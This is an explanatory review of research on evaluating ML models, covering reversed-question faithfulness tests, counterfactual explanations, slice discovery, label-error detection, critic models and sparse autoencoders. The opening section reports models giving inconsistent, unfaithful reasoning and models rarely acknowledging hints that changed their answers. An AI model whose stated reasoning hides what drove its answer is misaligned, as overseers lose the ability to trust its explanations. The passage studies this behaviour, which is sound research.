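For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that relied on comparing hemispheres would have answered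 yes to the second question.

Arcuschin and colleagues count a model as unfaithful on a pair of questions only if its accuracy on the two differs by at least 50 percentage points, it leans towards yes or no on questions of that type, and its errors go in that direction. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

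These rates are far lower than those from planted hints, but the two are not directly comparable because the tests use different denominators. Young cites a 2025 result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer. The hint test includes only answers that the hint is known to have changed, while the test with reversed questions includes all pairs, even the many where the model knew the answer. A low rate on ordinary questions may mean that hidden influences are rare, and is weak evidence of how often the model reports them when they occur.

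Without a planted cause, researchers must also infer what went wrong. When Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions, the range of rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous, so differences between models with rates well below that are hard to interpret.

Another possibility is that the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning may accurately reflect faulty recall. This could explain many of the pairs in which the model cited different facts for the two questions, but not those in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The latter made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across eight models.

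Arcuschin and colleagues suggest training models on reversed questions, and say that a similar method produced the 35-point gain in Hase and Potts. But that gain came from hints. Reversed questions were part of the more general set, where the gain was about 2 points.

### Counterfactuals that models propose for themselves

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reply is correct. The researchers used tables so small that they could run the model on every possible input. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers can find the smallest change that would flip any decision by comparing the model's predictions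 for all of them.

When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but the change was much larger than necessary. Asked what would bring a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the rules allowed in 46% of cases. That house had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The answer is true of the model, but it doesn't show which features mattered or how much.

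When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change in 2.9% of cases without this instruction and in 14.9% with it.

Poor arithmetic does not explain the failure, because o3 always identified the closest of four inputs in a separate test, yet its counterfactuals were no more reliable. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it wrote about the decision as if another model had made it, without trying to predict its own answer. An instruction to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

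Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on realistic inputs with more features. Models may plausibly get worse at finding the smallest change, but the paper's method cannot confirm this, because nobody can run a model on every possible loan application or medical record. In real use, a user could detect an invalid counterfactual by running the model again. To detect a valid one that changes far more than necessary, the user would have to search for a smaller change that also works.

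## Finding groups of inputs on which a model fails

A counterfactual concerns a single decision, but a developer who finds one mistake usually wants to know whether the model makes the same mistake on similar inputs. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that tests an object detector for self-driving cars on dash-cam photos. If the detector often misses stop signs in snow, the company can collect more snowy photos or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the detector does just as well in snow, these measures waste effort and may make the detector worse in other conditions. Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs on which a model often fails, when nobody has labelled the inputs by weather or any other relevant property.

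### How slice discovery works

Most algorithms for images first turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. They then sort the images into clusters, taking the model's errors into account, and rank the clusters from worst to best. A person looks at the top images in a cluster and describes what they have in common, for example "broccoli on pizza".

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take their embeddings from CLIP, a separate network that has learned to match pictures with captions. Their algorithm, also called Domino, then measures how well an image fits cluster *j* as

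fit = P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · P(*y* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> · P(*ŷ* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>,

where P(*j*) is the cluster's share of all images, *z* is the embedding, *y* the true label and *ŷ* the model's prediction. A higher γ makes the clusters depend more on the type of error and less on what the images show. Domino ranks first the clusters in which labels and predictions differ most. Because CLIP also gives phrases an embedding, Domino can suggest a description from a list of thousands.

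PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, uses the activations in the last hidden layer of the model under test instead of a separate network. It compresses them to two numbers per image, adds the model's confidence as a third and clusters the resulting points. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 16 and ranks above a cluster of 10 images that are all misclassified, which scores 10.

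A model's activations may not distinguish groups that the model never learned to tell apart. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested both kinds of embedding on trained photo classifiers, and activations did nearly 15 percentage points worse than CLIP. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a shortcut, presumably because its activations then contained information about the shortcut.

### Three ways to make the known answer

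In tabular data, a slice can be a simple condition such as "country = Germany and gender = male", so no embedding is needed. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which tries conditions on one feature first and then adds more. It keeps a slice if the model's loss there is significantly higher than elsewhere and the difference is large enough. Testing many slices produces false alarms. At a 5% error rate per test, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one. Slice Finder therefore sets a limited allowance for errors, which each test reduces and each significant result partly restores.

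To test Slice Finder on slices known to be bad, Chung and colleagues chose random slices of the data and flipped each label in them with 50% probability, so no model could do better than chance there. On artificial data with a perfect classifier, these were the only bad slices. Slice Finder scored lower on real census data, partly because that data already contained other bad slices. Nobody knew which these were, so finding one counted as a mistake.

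Eyuboglu and colleagues built a much larger test, with 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which the model fails. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each slice was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanies the label, such as the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. They trained models on these data and kept those that were less accurate on the slice. Since a trained model may also fail on other groups, they also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with more errors inside the slice than outside. The simulated models are unlikely to have any other describable weakness, but they have no activations, so methods like PlaneSpot can't run on them.

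Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But for slices created by a correlation in photographs, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. If a bird detector relies on the sky, for instance, its false alarms are mostly pictures of sky without birds, so sorting is enough to group them together.

Plumb and colleagues' SpotCheck provides a complete list of a model's blindspots. A program draws images of simple shapes, and a network learns to detect squares in them. In certain groups, such as images with both a square and a circle, every training image has the wrong label. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them, which rules out other blindspots.

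### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

With a complete list, researchers can count both missed blindspots and false alarms. In SpotCheck, a reported group *C* belongs to a true blindspot *B* if at least 80% of its images come from *B*:

|*C* ∩ *B*| / |*C*| ≥ 0.8.

The method has found *B* if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of *B*'s images. The two scores are then

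discovery rate = blindspots found / all true blindspots,

false discovery rate = reported groups that belong to no blindspot / all reported groups.

Suppose a model has two blindspots of 100 images each, "squares with circles" and "squares with text", and a method reports four groups. The first two groups contain only images from the first blindspot, 45 in one and 40 different ones in the other. Together they cover 85% of that blindspot, so the method has found it. The third group contains 60 images from the second blindspot, which is too few to count as finding it. The fourth mixes 15 images from each blindspot, so it counts as a false discovery even though the model is wrong on every image in it. The discovery rate is therefore 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/4. Merging blindspots in this way explained a significant portion of the failures in SpotCheck.

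The table shows average results for 100 networks trained on artificial images and 65 trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For the photographs, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Method | Discovery rate, artificial | False discovery rate, artificial | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
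| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The false discovery rate leaves out networks for which a method found nothing, so Barlow's low rate is less impressive than it looks.

### What makes blindspots hard to find

When a model had several blindspots, they were harder to find and the methods raised more false alarms. Every method except Spotlight did worse on narrowly defined blindspots. All methods had trouble with blindspots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. The kind of feature that defined a blindspot affected Domino and Barlow, which rely on outside networks, more than PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the model's own activations.

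Choosing a method's settings is also difficult. Two versions of Spotlight did almost equally well on average but differed considerably on broad and narrow blindspots. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 networks with known blindspots, which a developer with a real model cannot do.

Plumb and colleagues then checked whether the number and narrowness of blindspots also affect discovery in photographs. In one task, the networks had to detect animals, and the planted blindspots were broad ("zebras") or narrow ("elephants with people"). Networks with several planted blindspots were less likely to learn the narrow ones, which mixed up the two effects, so the team trained additional networks in which only the number or only the narrowness varied. Both effects appeared again. Results on SpotCheck therefore correctly predicted what makes discovery harder, but not how often a method succeeds.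 PlaneSpot's lead also depended on the mix of blindspots, since Domino did better on photographs when a network had a single broad one.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

These tests compare sets of images, but a developer needs a correct description. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SpotCheck, tested this with errors that nobody had planted. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm returned four slices per object. For comparison, the researchers made slices from randomly chosen errors.

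Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from. For each slice, they looked at 20 images, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, and selected the images that matched their description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for photos that matched the description and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They then compared the model's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on 100 typical photos of the object, also selected with CLIP. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the described group. The researchers excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136.

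Of the remaining hypotheses, 35% were correct for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino differed significantly from random errors (p = 0.0007, compared with 0.38 for PlaneSpot). Domino was therefore useful, but about a quarter of these hypotheses were still wrong. All three viewers of a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

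### Did the ranking reverse?

PlaneSpot had done best on SpotCheck and, by a smaller margin, on photographs with planted blindspots, but here it did worse than Domino. The evidence for a real reversal is weak, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.059) and comes from one model and 20 slices per algorithm. Each slice received three hypotheses and each student wrote several, so the answers are not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

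The result also depends on how one checks the hypotheses, and Johnson and colleagues tried two other ways. The first compares photos that match the description with all photos of the object, not just typical ones. The second makes the same comparison but searches for photos that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

| Source of slices | Main check | All photos as comparison | Different search |
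|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The methods rank in the same order in all three checks, but Domino's lead over PlaneSpot is significant only in the last column (p = 0.03). All three checks use CLIP to find photos, which may favour Domino because it also uses CLIP to form its clusters.

The two tests also measure different things. A method scores well on SpotCheck if it recovers most of every blindspot, while this study counts how many descriptions of the top four slices are true. PlaneSpot could be better at the first and worse at the second. The study shows that a large lead on artificial images doesn't guarantee a lead with real users. Researchers would need more models and many more slices to establish that Domino is better for those users.

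### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Earlier evaluations often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. The two algorithms were about equal on this measure. Participants matched an average of 12.9 of 20 images to their description for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. But coherence did not predict whether a description was correct, and its correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices.

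Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms are designed to find errors. As in the example of zebras with people, an algorithm may return only the failures from a group on which the model does well. The slice is then coherent, but its description is misleading.

Domino's algorithm can separate a model's failures from successes that look just like them. Suppose two photos have the same embedding and label, but the model got only one of them right. For a cluster where 80% of predictions are wrong, Domino's formula makes the failed photo fit 0.8<sup>γ</sup>/0.2<sup>γ</sup> = 4<sup>γ</sup> times better than the other. Johnson and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes the ratio about a million.

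A developer can guard against this by measuring accuracy on all inputs that match the description, including those outside the slice. One participant asked for this measurement to see how good a description was. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools look for counterexamples rather than more images that support the user's idea.

### Collecting every input that fits a description

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, automate this check for text. Suppose a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments makes too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to decide whether each comment is related to Muslims, even if the comment contains no obvious keyword. The resulting slice includes comments that the filter handled correctly, so the error rate on the slice describes the whole group.

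Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. The models under test did significantly worse on seven of these. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other, even though its slices had an average F1 score of only 72%. Some of its apparent errors may have been mistakes in the reference labels. The researchers thought that 24 of 40 comments SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake did belong.

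The developer still has to think of where the model might fail and word that suspicion well. A researcher who tried the tool wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, but asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she".

### Grouping errors by their cause

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", whether or not the images look alike. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a given training image. It then clusters test images whose losses depend on the training data in similar ways.

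In one case, this put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The training images that did most to cause the errors all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes, although a person would probably call the slice incoherent.

InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Eyuboglu and colleagues' test. On part of SpotCheck, InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 versus 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07). Which method is better there depends on how much time a developer can spend on false alarms.

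Wang and colleagues also added a tag, stripes or a blur to one age group of the hand X-rays that Adebayo and colleagues had used to test heat maps, but left the test images clean. For each signal, InfEmbed found a slice of errors from the affected age group, and about 80% of the training images most responsible for those errors contained the signal. This worked even for the blur, which heat maps barely highlighted. The user must still notice what the training images have in common, and the test data must contain the relevant errors. These benchmarks also don't test whether a person can put the problem into words, a step that Johnson and colleagues found difficult.

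### Language models that propose hypotheses

Newer methods use language models for more of that step. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and add others based on descriptions of sample images. A second model, which can process images, scores how well each object fits each condition. The program keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

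This check avoids the main flaw of slices made only of failures because it includes objects that the detector handled correctly. But some conditions could pass by chance, because the program sorts the objects by fit, looks at many short stretches of the list, which may contain as few as five objects, and uses the one where errors rise most steeply. The paper also tries a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

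The benchmark in *GH-ESD* uses real errors made by four object detectors and a model that outlines objects. Three researchers defined 42 types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The researchers then replaced all other errors with correct answers. Every remaining error therefore has a known type, but the benchmark excludes failures the researchers hadn't thought of, which slice discovery is meant to find. On object detection, the paper's new method had a precision of 0.73 among its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for the best competitor.

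Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that an outside model may describe a slice by something the tested model does not use. They work with models that predict the label from concepts, like the skin-cancer model that looks for dots and streaks. Their method groups errors by the concepts that the model got wrong, so the description is based on the model's own calculation. But it clusters only the misclassified images, so it does not show what share of similar images the model gets right. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) still requires slices to be as coherent as possible.

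A developer can also test a slice by trying to repair the model. *HiBug2* (2025) states that error slices "have no ground truths" and reports that fixing one slice also improved accuracy on slices that overlapped with it. Several slices may therefore share a cause, so a model may have fewer separate faults than error slices.

Two recent methods create new test cases instead of searching a fixed dataset. *FailureAtlas* (2025) varies the prompts given to text-to-image models to find the smallest set of attributes that causes a failure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for recurring failures of language models within a fixed number of attempts. It defines a failure mode as a structured subset of the failed cases, so a developer should also test similar questions that the model might answer correctly before concluding that the model fails on all of them.

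## Planted label errors and planted mistakes

When a model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, give the example of a review in the widely used IMDB dataset that calls a film's content "pretty horrible" but is labelled positive. Wrong labels in training data can teach a model the wrong rule, and wrong labels in test data distort its measured accuracy. Chong and colleagues cite estimates that 1–5% of labels in common benchmarks are wrong, and as many as 20% in some datasets. Rechecking every label would cost too much, so developers use a detector to pick out suspicious ones.

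### Three ways to find a wrong label

The simplest detector ranks labels by the model's loss,

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the label *y* for the input *x*. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Chong and colleagues train a language model on one part of the data and rank the labels in another part, which the model cannot have memorised. A close relative of the loss, the margin, is the score of the strongest competing class minus the score of the given label.

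A model may be more confident about some classes than others, so confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on items with that label (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*). Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for wolves. If the model gives a picture labelled "dog" a 0.65 probability of being a wolf, the method counts it as a probable wolf. The method does not flag a picture labelled "wolf" with a 0.65 probability of being a dog, because 0.65 is below the dog threshold.

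A third approach compares each item with similar ones. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) turns each text into an embedding, averages the embeddings for each label, and flags the texts farthest from their own label's average. Other methods check whether an item's nearest neighbours share its label.

### How researchers plant wrong labels

To plant uniform errors, researchers give randomly chosen items a random wrong label. With class-dependent errors, some wrong labels are more likely than others, so a cat may be labeled "dog" more often than "truck". In both schemes, an item's chance of getting a wrong label doesn't depend on anything beyond its class, so a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one.

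Chong and colleagues instead take errors from real annotators, which requires data that several people have labelled. In one version, they replace some of the final labels with labels from people who disagreed. In another, they pick an annotator at random, use all of that person's dissenting labels, and repeat with more annotators until they reach the desired error rate. This reproduces the habits of badly trained annotators. In a third version, they use a crowd's majority vote in place of experts' labels.

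Researchers can also imitate human confusion without any record of disagreement. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) do this in *NoisywikiHow* with headings from how-to articles in 158 categories. For each heading, they find the closest in meaning from a different category, and they swap the closest pairs first. The resulting errors depend on the input, as human errors do. However, they use a model to measure closeness, and Chong and colleagues cite evidence that errors made this way may favour detectors built on similar models.

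### Why human errors are harder to detect

Chong and colleagues compared uniform, class-dependent and human label errors on 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. They trained models on versions of the data with up to 20% wrong labels. Accuracy on correct test labels stayed high with uniform or class-dependent errors but fell steadily as the rate of human errors rose. Over the same increase in human errors, accuracy on equally faulty test labels appeared to improve.

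The reason is that human errors depend on the input. If annotators often mislabel the same kind of word, the model can learn the mistake as a rule and give the wrong label a high probability. A random flip follows no pattern, so its loss stands out. The losses of human errors overlapped with those of correct labels much more than the losses of random flips did. Chong and colleagues saw the same overlap for real errors in IMDB that paid checkers had confirmed.

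The detector's accuracy also depends on how many annotators share a mistake. The paper's main detector averages the predictions of three language models. When 5% of the labels were errors from individual annotators and the detector flagged as many labels as there were errors, 66% of its flags were correct. When the errors came from the crowd's majority vote, only 48% were correct, even though errors were four times as common and flagging labels at random would have been correct about 20% of the time.

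Cleaning the validation and test labels with this detector therefore worked much better for individual errors, where it raised a model's measured accuracy from 89.3% to 92.9%, close to its true accuracy of 93.0%. For the majority's errors, cleaning lowered measured accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.5%, still well above the true accuracy of 82.0%.

### How the error rate changes a detector's value

Let *r* be the share of labels that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, and *f* the share of correct labels that it flags. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

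precision = *r*·*s* / (*r*·*s* + (1 − *r*)·*f*).

For a detector that catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, the results for 10,000 labels are as follows.

| Wrong labels | Errors caught | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 | 600 | 84% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

Researchers often plant errors at rates of 20% or more, so the precision they measure can be several times higher than the same detector would reach on a typical dataset. The detector may still be useful when only 3% of labels are wrong. Someone who rechecks its 1,210 flags will find 240 errors, compared with about 36 among the same number of randomly chosen labels. But a developer who deletes every flagged item unchecked will discard four correctly labeled items for each mislabeled one.

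In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) tested a loss-based detector on both planted and real errors in images where labels are boxes around objects. They altered 20% of the boxes by deleting them, moving them, changing their class or putting them where there was no object. On driving scenes from the BDD dataset, the detector had an AUC, which does not depend on how common errors are, of 92% to 96%. When they applied it to BDD's original labels and checked its top 200 flags by hand, 15.5% were correct. A low figure is unsurprising, because they had chosen BDD for the planted test as a dataset that seemed to contain few real errors, and they counted doubtful cases as false alarms.

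On three other public datasets, precision in the top 200 was between 11.5% and 47.5%. Schubert and colleagues noticed that the most common real error in two of them was a missing box. When they searched only for missing boxes, precision rose from 24.5% to 61.0% on one dataset and from 11.5% to 71.5% on the other. They had to inspect the data to learn which error to look for, because a planted test with equal numbers of four error types cannot show which type is most common in real data.

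### Comparisons of methods on artificial and real errors

Chen and colleagues compared eight cleaning methods on classifying the sentiment of short texts. Four methods flagged suspicious labels for people to recheck, and the other four adjusted the training to tolerate errors. With artificial class-dependent errors, all eight led to similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points between methods, compared with 0.34 for errors from real annotators. They think the smaller figure suggests that artificial errors hide differences between methods.

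The contrast is too small to support a strong conclusion. The best and worst methods were 0.9 points apart in both cases, while retraining the same model on this task with a different random seed changed its accuracy by about 1.5 points. The accuracy of the final model is also a poor measure of how well a method detects errors. On real annotators' errors, 60% of one method's flags were correct, compared with 19% of another's, yet the resulting models were 56.5% and 56.6% accurate.

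In October 2025, Pickler and colleagues measured detection directly. Each method flagged as many labels as there were errors, and its score was the share of errors it missed. Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, this is also the share of flags that are wrong. The table compares the loss at the end of training, a margin computed from probabilities averaged over all of training, and one version of confident learning. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the last two datasets contain pictures of clothes and food.

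| Data and errors | Wrong labels | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 50% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one fixed wrong class per class | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human, combined labels | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, human, worst labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
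| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N, real | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 44.7% |

All three methods missed more real errors than uniform ones. The error rate explains only part of this, because on the same photographs the averaged margin missed over twice as many human errors when 40% of labels were wrong as uniform errors when 50% were wrong. Errors were harder to find in the combined human labels than in the worst ones, probably both because they were rarer and because the mistakes that remain after combining several people's labels are ones that several people tend to make.

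The averaged margin did well throughout, so some of the ranking transferred. Pickler and colleagues suggest that margins suit real errors because people usually confuse a few related classes. But a more elaborate method did not transfer as well. It clusters items by how the model's agreement with their labels changes during training. It was the best method on fixed wrong classes, where it missed 5.3% of the errors, but it missed 32.5% of those in the combined human labels. Most methods did no better than chance on one class of Clothing1M, in which 1,185 of 1,334 labels were wrong. Training a model mainly on wrong labels will tend to make the correct ones look like errors.

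In real use, nobody knows how many labels to flag, and finding out how many errors a method missed would usually require rechecking the entire dataset. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, therefore used indirect evidence. Their detector checks labels that transcribe the text in photographs, and it scored an F1 of 98.45% on planted errors. On real data, they removed the 8.7% of images it flagged and retrained three text-recognition models. These models were 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than models trained after removing the same number of random images. The detector evidently picked out worse images than random selection did, but the gain does not show what share of the flagged images had wrong labels.

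Even when people check the flagged labels, the result depends on the checkers. Chong and colleagues found that some paid workers in an earlier study had spent too little time reading. They repeated the check of 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews with stricter controls, and the share of labels judged to be errors fell from 73% to 51%. Two thirds of the labels that the new check found correct had been counted as errors in the earlier study.

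### Critics and mistakes that a model makes itself

In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Reviewers inserted bugs and described them, so OpenAI could check whether a critique mentioned them. OpenAI also tested the critic on ChatGPT's own bugs that an earlier reviewer had noticed, and reported that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. This second test is closer to real use, but it leaves out bugs that no reviewer had noticed, which people most need a critic to find.

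Later work on self-correction shows that results for inserted and natural mistakes can differ widely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed an idea from self-driving cars, where developers shift the simulated camera off course and train the system to steer back. They trained three small language models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

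The researchers cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. Some errors were injected. Others were natural, made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen still recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors, but it corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of injected ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it often repeated the wrong step.

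Accuracy on complete problems rose by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

The injected errors looked realistic. Wu and colleagues designed them after studying the models' real mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. For each model, they took 100 natural multiplication errors and generated 10,000 injected errors for the same step. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors exactly matched an injected one.

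Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step might be as hard as doing it. But the models also failed on natural errors in Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. They conclude that the models learned to correct injected errors but not the mistakes the models were prone to make in a particular context.

The parallel with label errors makes this plausible. An injected error usually replaces a step that the model would have got right, so the model can detect that the step differs from its own answer. A natural error occurs where the model's own answer is wrong, so there is no such difference to detect. Similarly, a model assigns a low loss to a wrong label when it has learned the annotators' mistake. This would also explain why the models repeated wrong steps after their output acknowledged a mistake. Wu and colleagues think that reinforcement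 learning teaches self-correction successfully because the model is trained on its own errors.

Their experiment shows that a test result on injected errors may not transfer to natural errors, even when the texts of the two closely match. It covers only small models and one way of training them, so it does not show that every critic will fail on natural mistakes. A critic that is a different or stronger model may not share the misconceptions that led to the mistakes.

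### Artificial student bugs

Wu and colleagues tried early on to get more natural errors by asking a language model to write them, but the model often admitted that it was making a mistake or made an implausible one. Keramati, Cao and colleagues had more success with the kind of programs beginners write, in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (June 2026). They asked five models for faulty solutions to 37 exercises, with exactly one logical error in each solution, and compared them with 74,080 distinct faulty programs by students.

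Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing which were real. The artificial ones came from Claude Sonnet 4, which had given the most consistently student-like results. The judges took 83.7% of the artificial programs for students' work and rated them more plausible than the real ones (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5).

The 83.7% figure alone cannot show that the two kinds of program are indistinguishable, as Keramati and colleagues describe them, because the paper does not report how often the judges took real programs for students' work. The judges could not tell the difference if that share was 84%, but they often could if it was 99%.

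The types of error also differed clearly.

| Main error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary case, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method of solution | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The artificial bugs were tidier than the real ones partly because the instructions specified a single error. The plausibility scale also favoured programs with one recognisable misconception, so a real program could get a low rating for being messy. A high rating from experts is therefore weak evidence that artificial errors resemble real ones.

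The difference in the mix of bug types can distort a test even if each artificial bug is realistic. Suppose a tutoring tool finds 90% of condition and boundary errors but only 50% of all others. It would find 77% of the artificial bugs and 65% of the students' bugs. A developer can correct for this by weighting each type by how common it is among students, but only if the tool does equally well on real and artificial bugs of the same type. The weights also have to come from students' programs, and a new exercise has none. The artificial bugs resembled the students' bugs least on the exercises with the most student submissions.

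## Sparse autoencoders on artificial and real activations

Researchers can compare artificial student bugs with thousands of real ones. They have no such collection for a language model's internal activations, because nobody knows which concepts these numbers represent. To look for these concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. People then label each item by looking at the texts in which it is active. Anthropic, for example, found an item for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every answer.

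### Activations as sums of directions

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons, and gives each one a direction in the space of activations. A list *x* of *n* activations is then

*x* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a<sub>m</sub>f<sub>m</sub>*,

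where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of feature *j* and *a<sub>j</sub>* is its strength. There are many more features than activations (*m* is much larger than *n*), but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text.

Suppose three features share two neurons, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative results identifies the right feature. If the first two are active, each at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Ignoring the negative result still identifies the right features, but at half their true strength. Sharing neurons therefore works well only while few features are active at once.

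A sparse autoencoder does a similar calculation with directions it has learned:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

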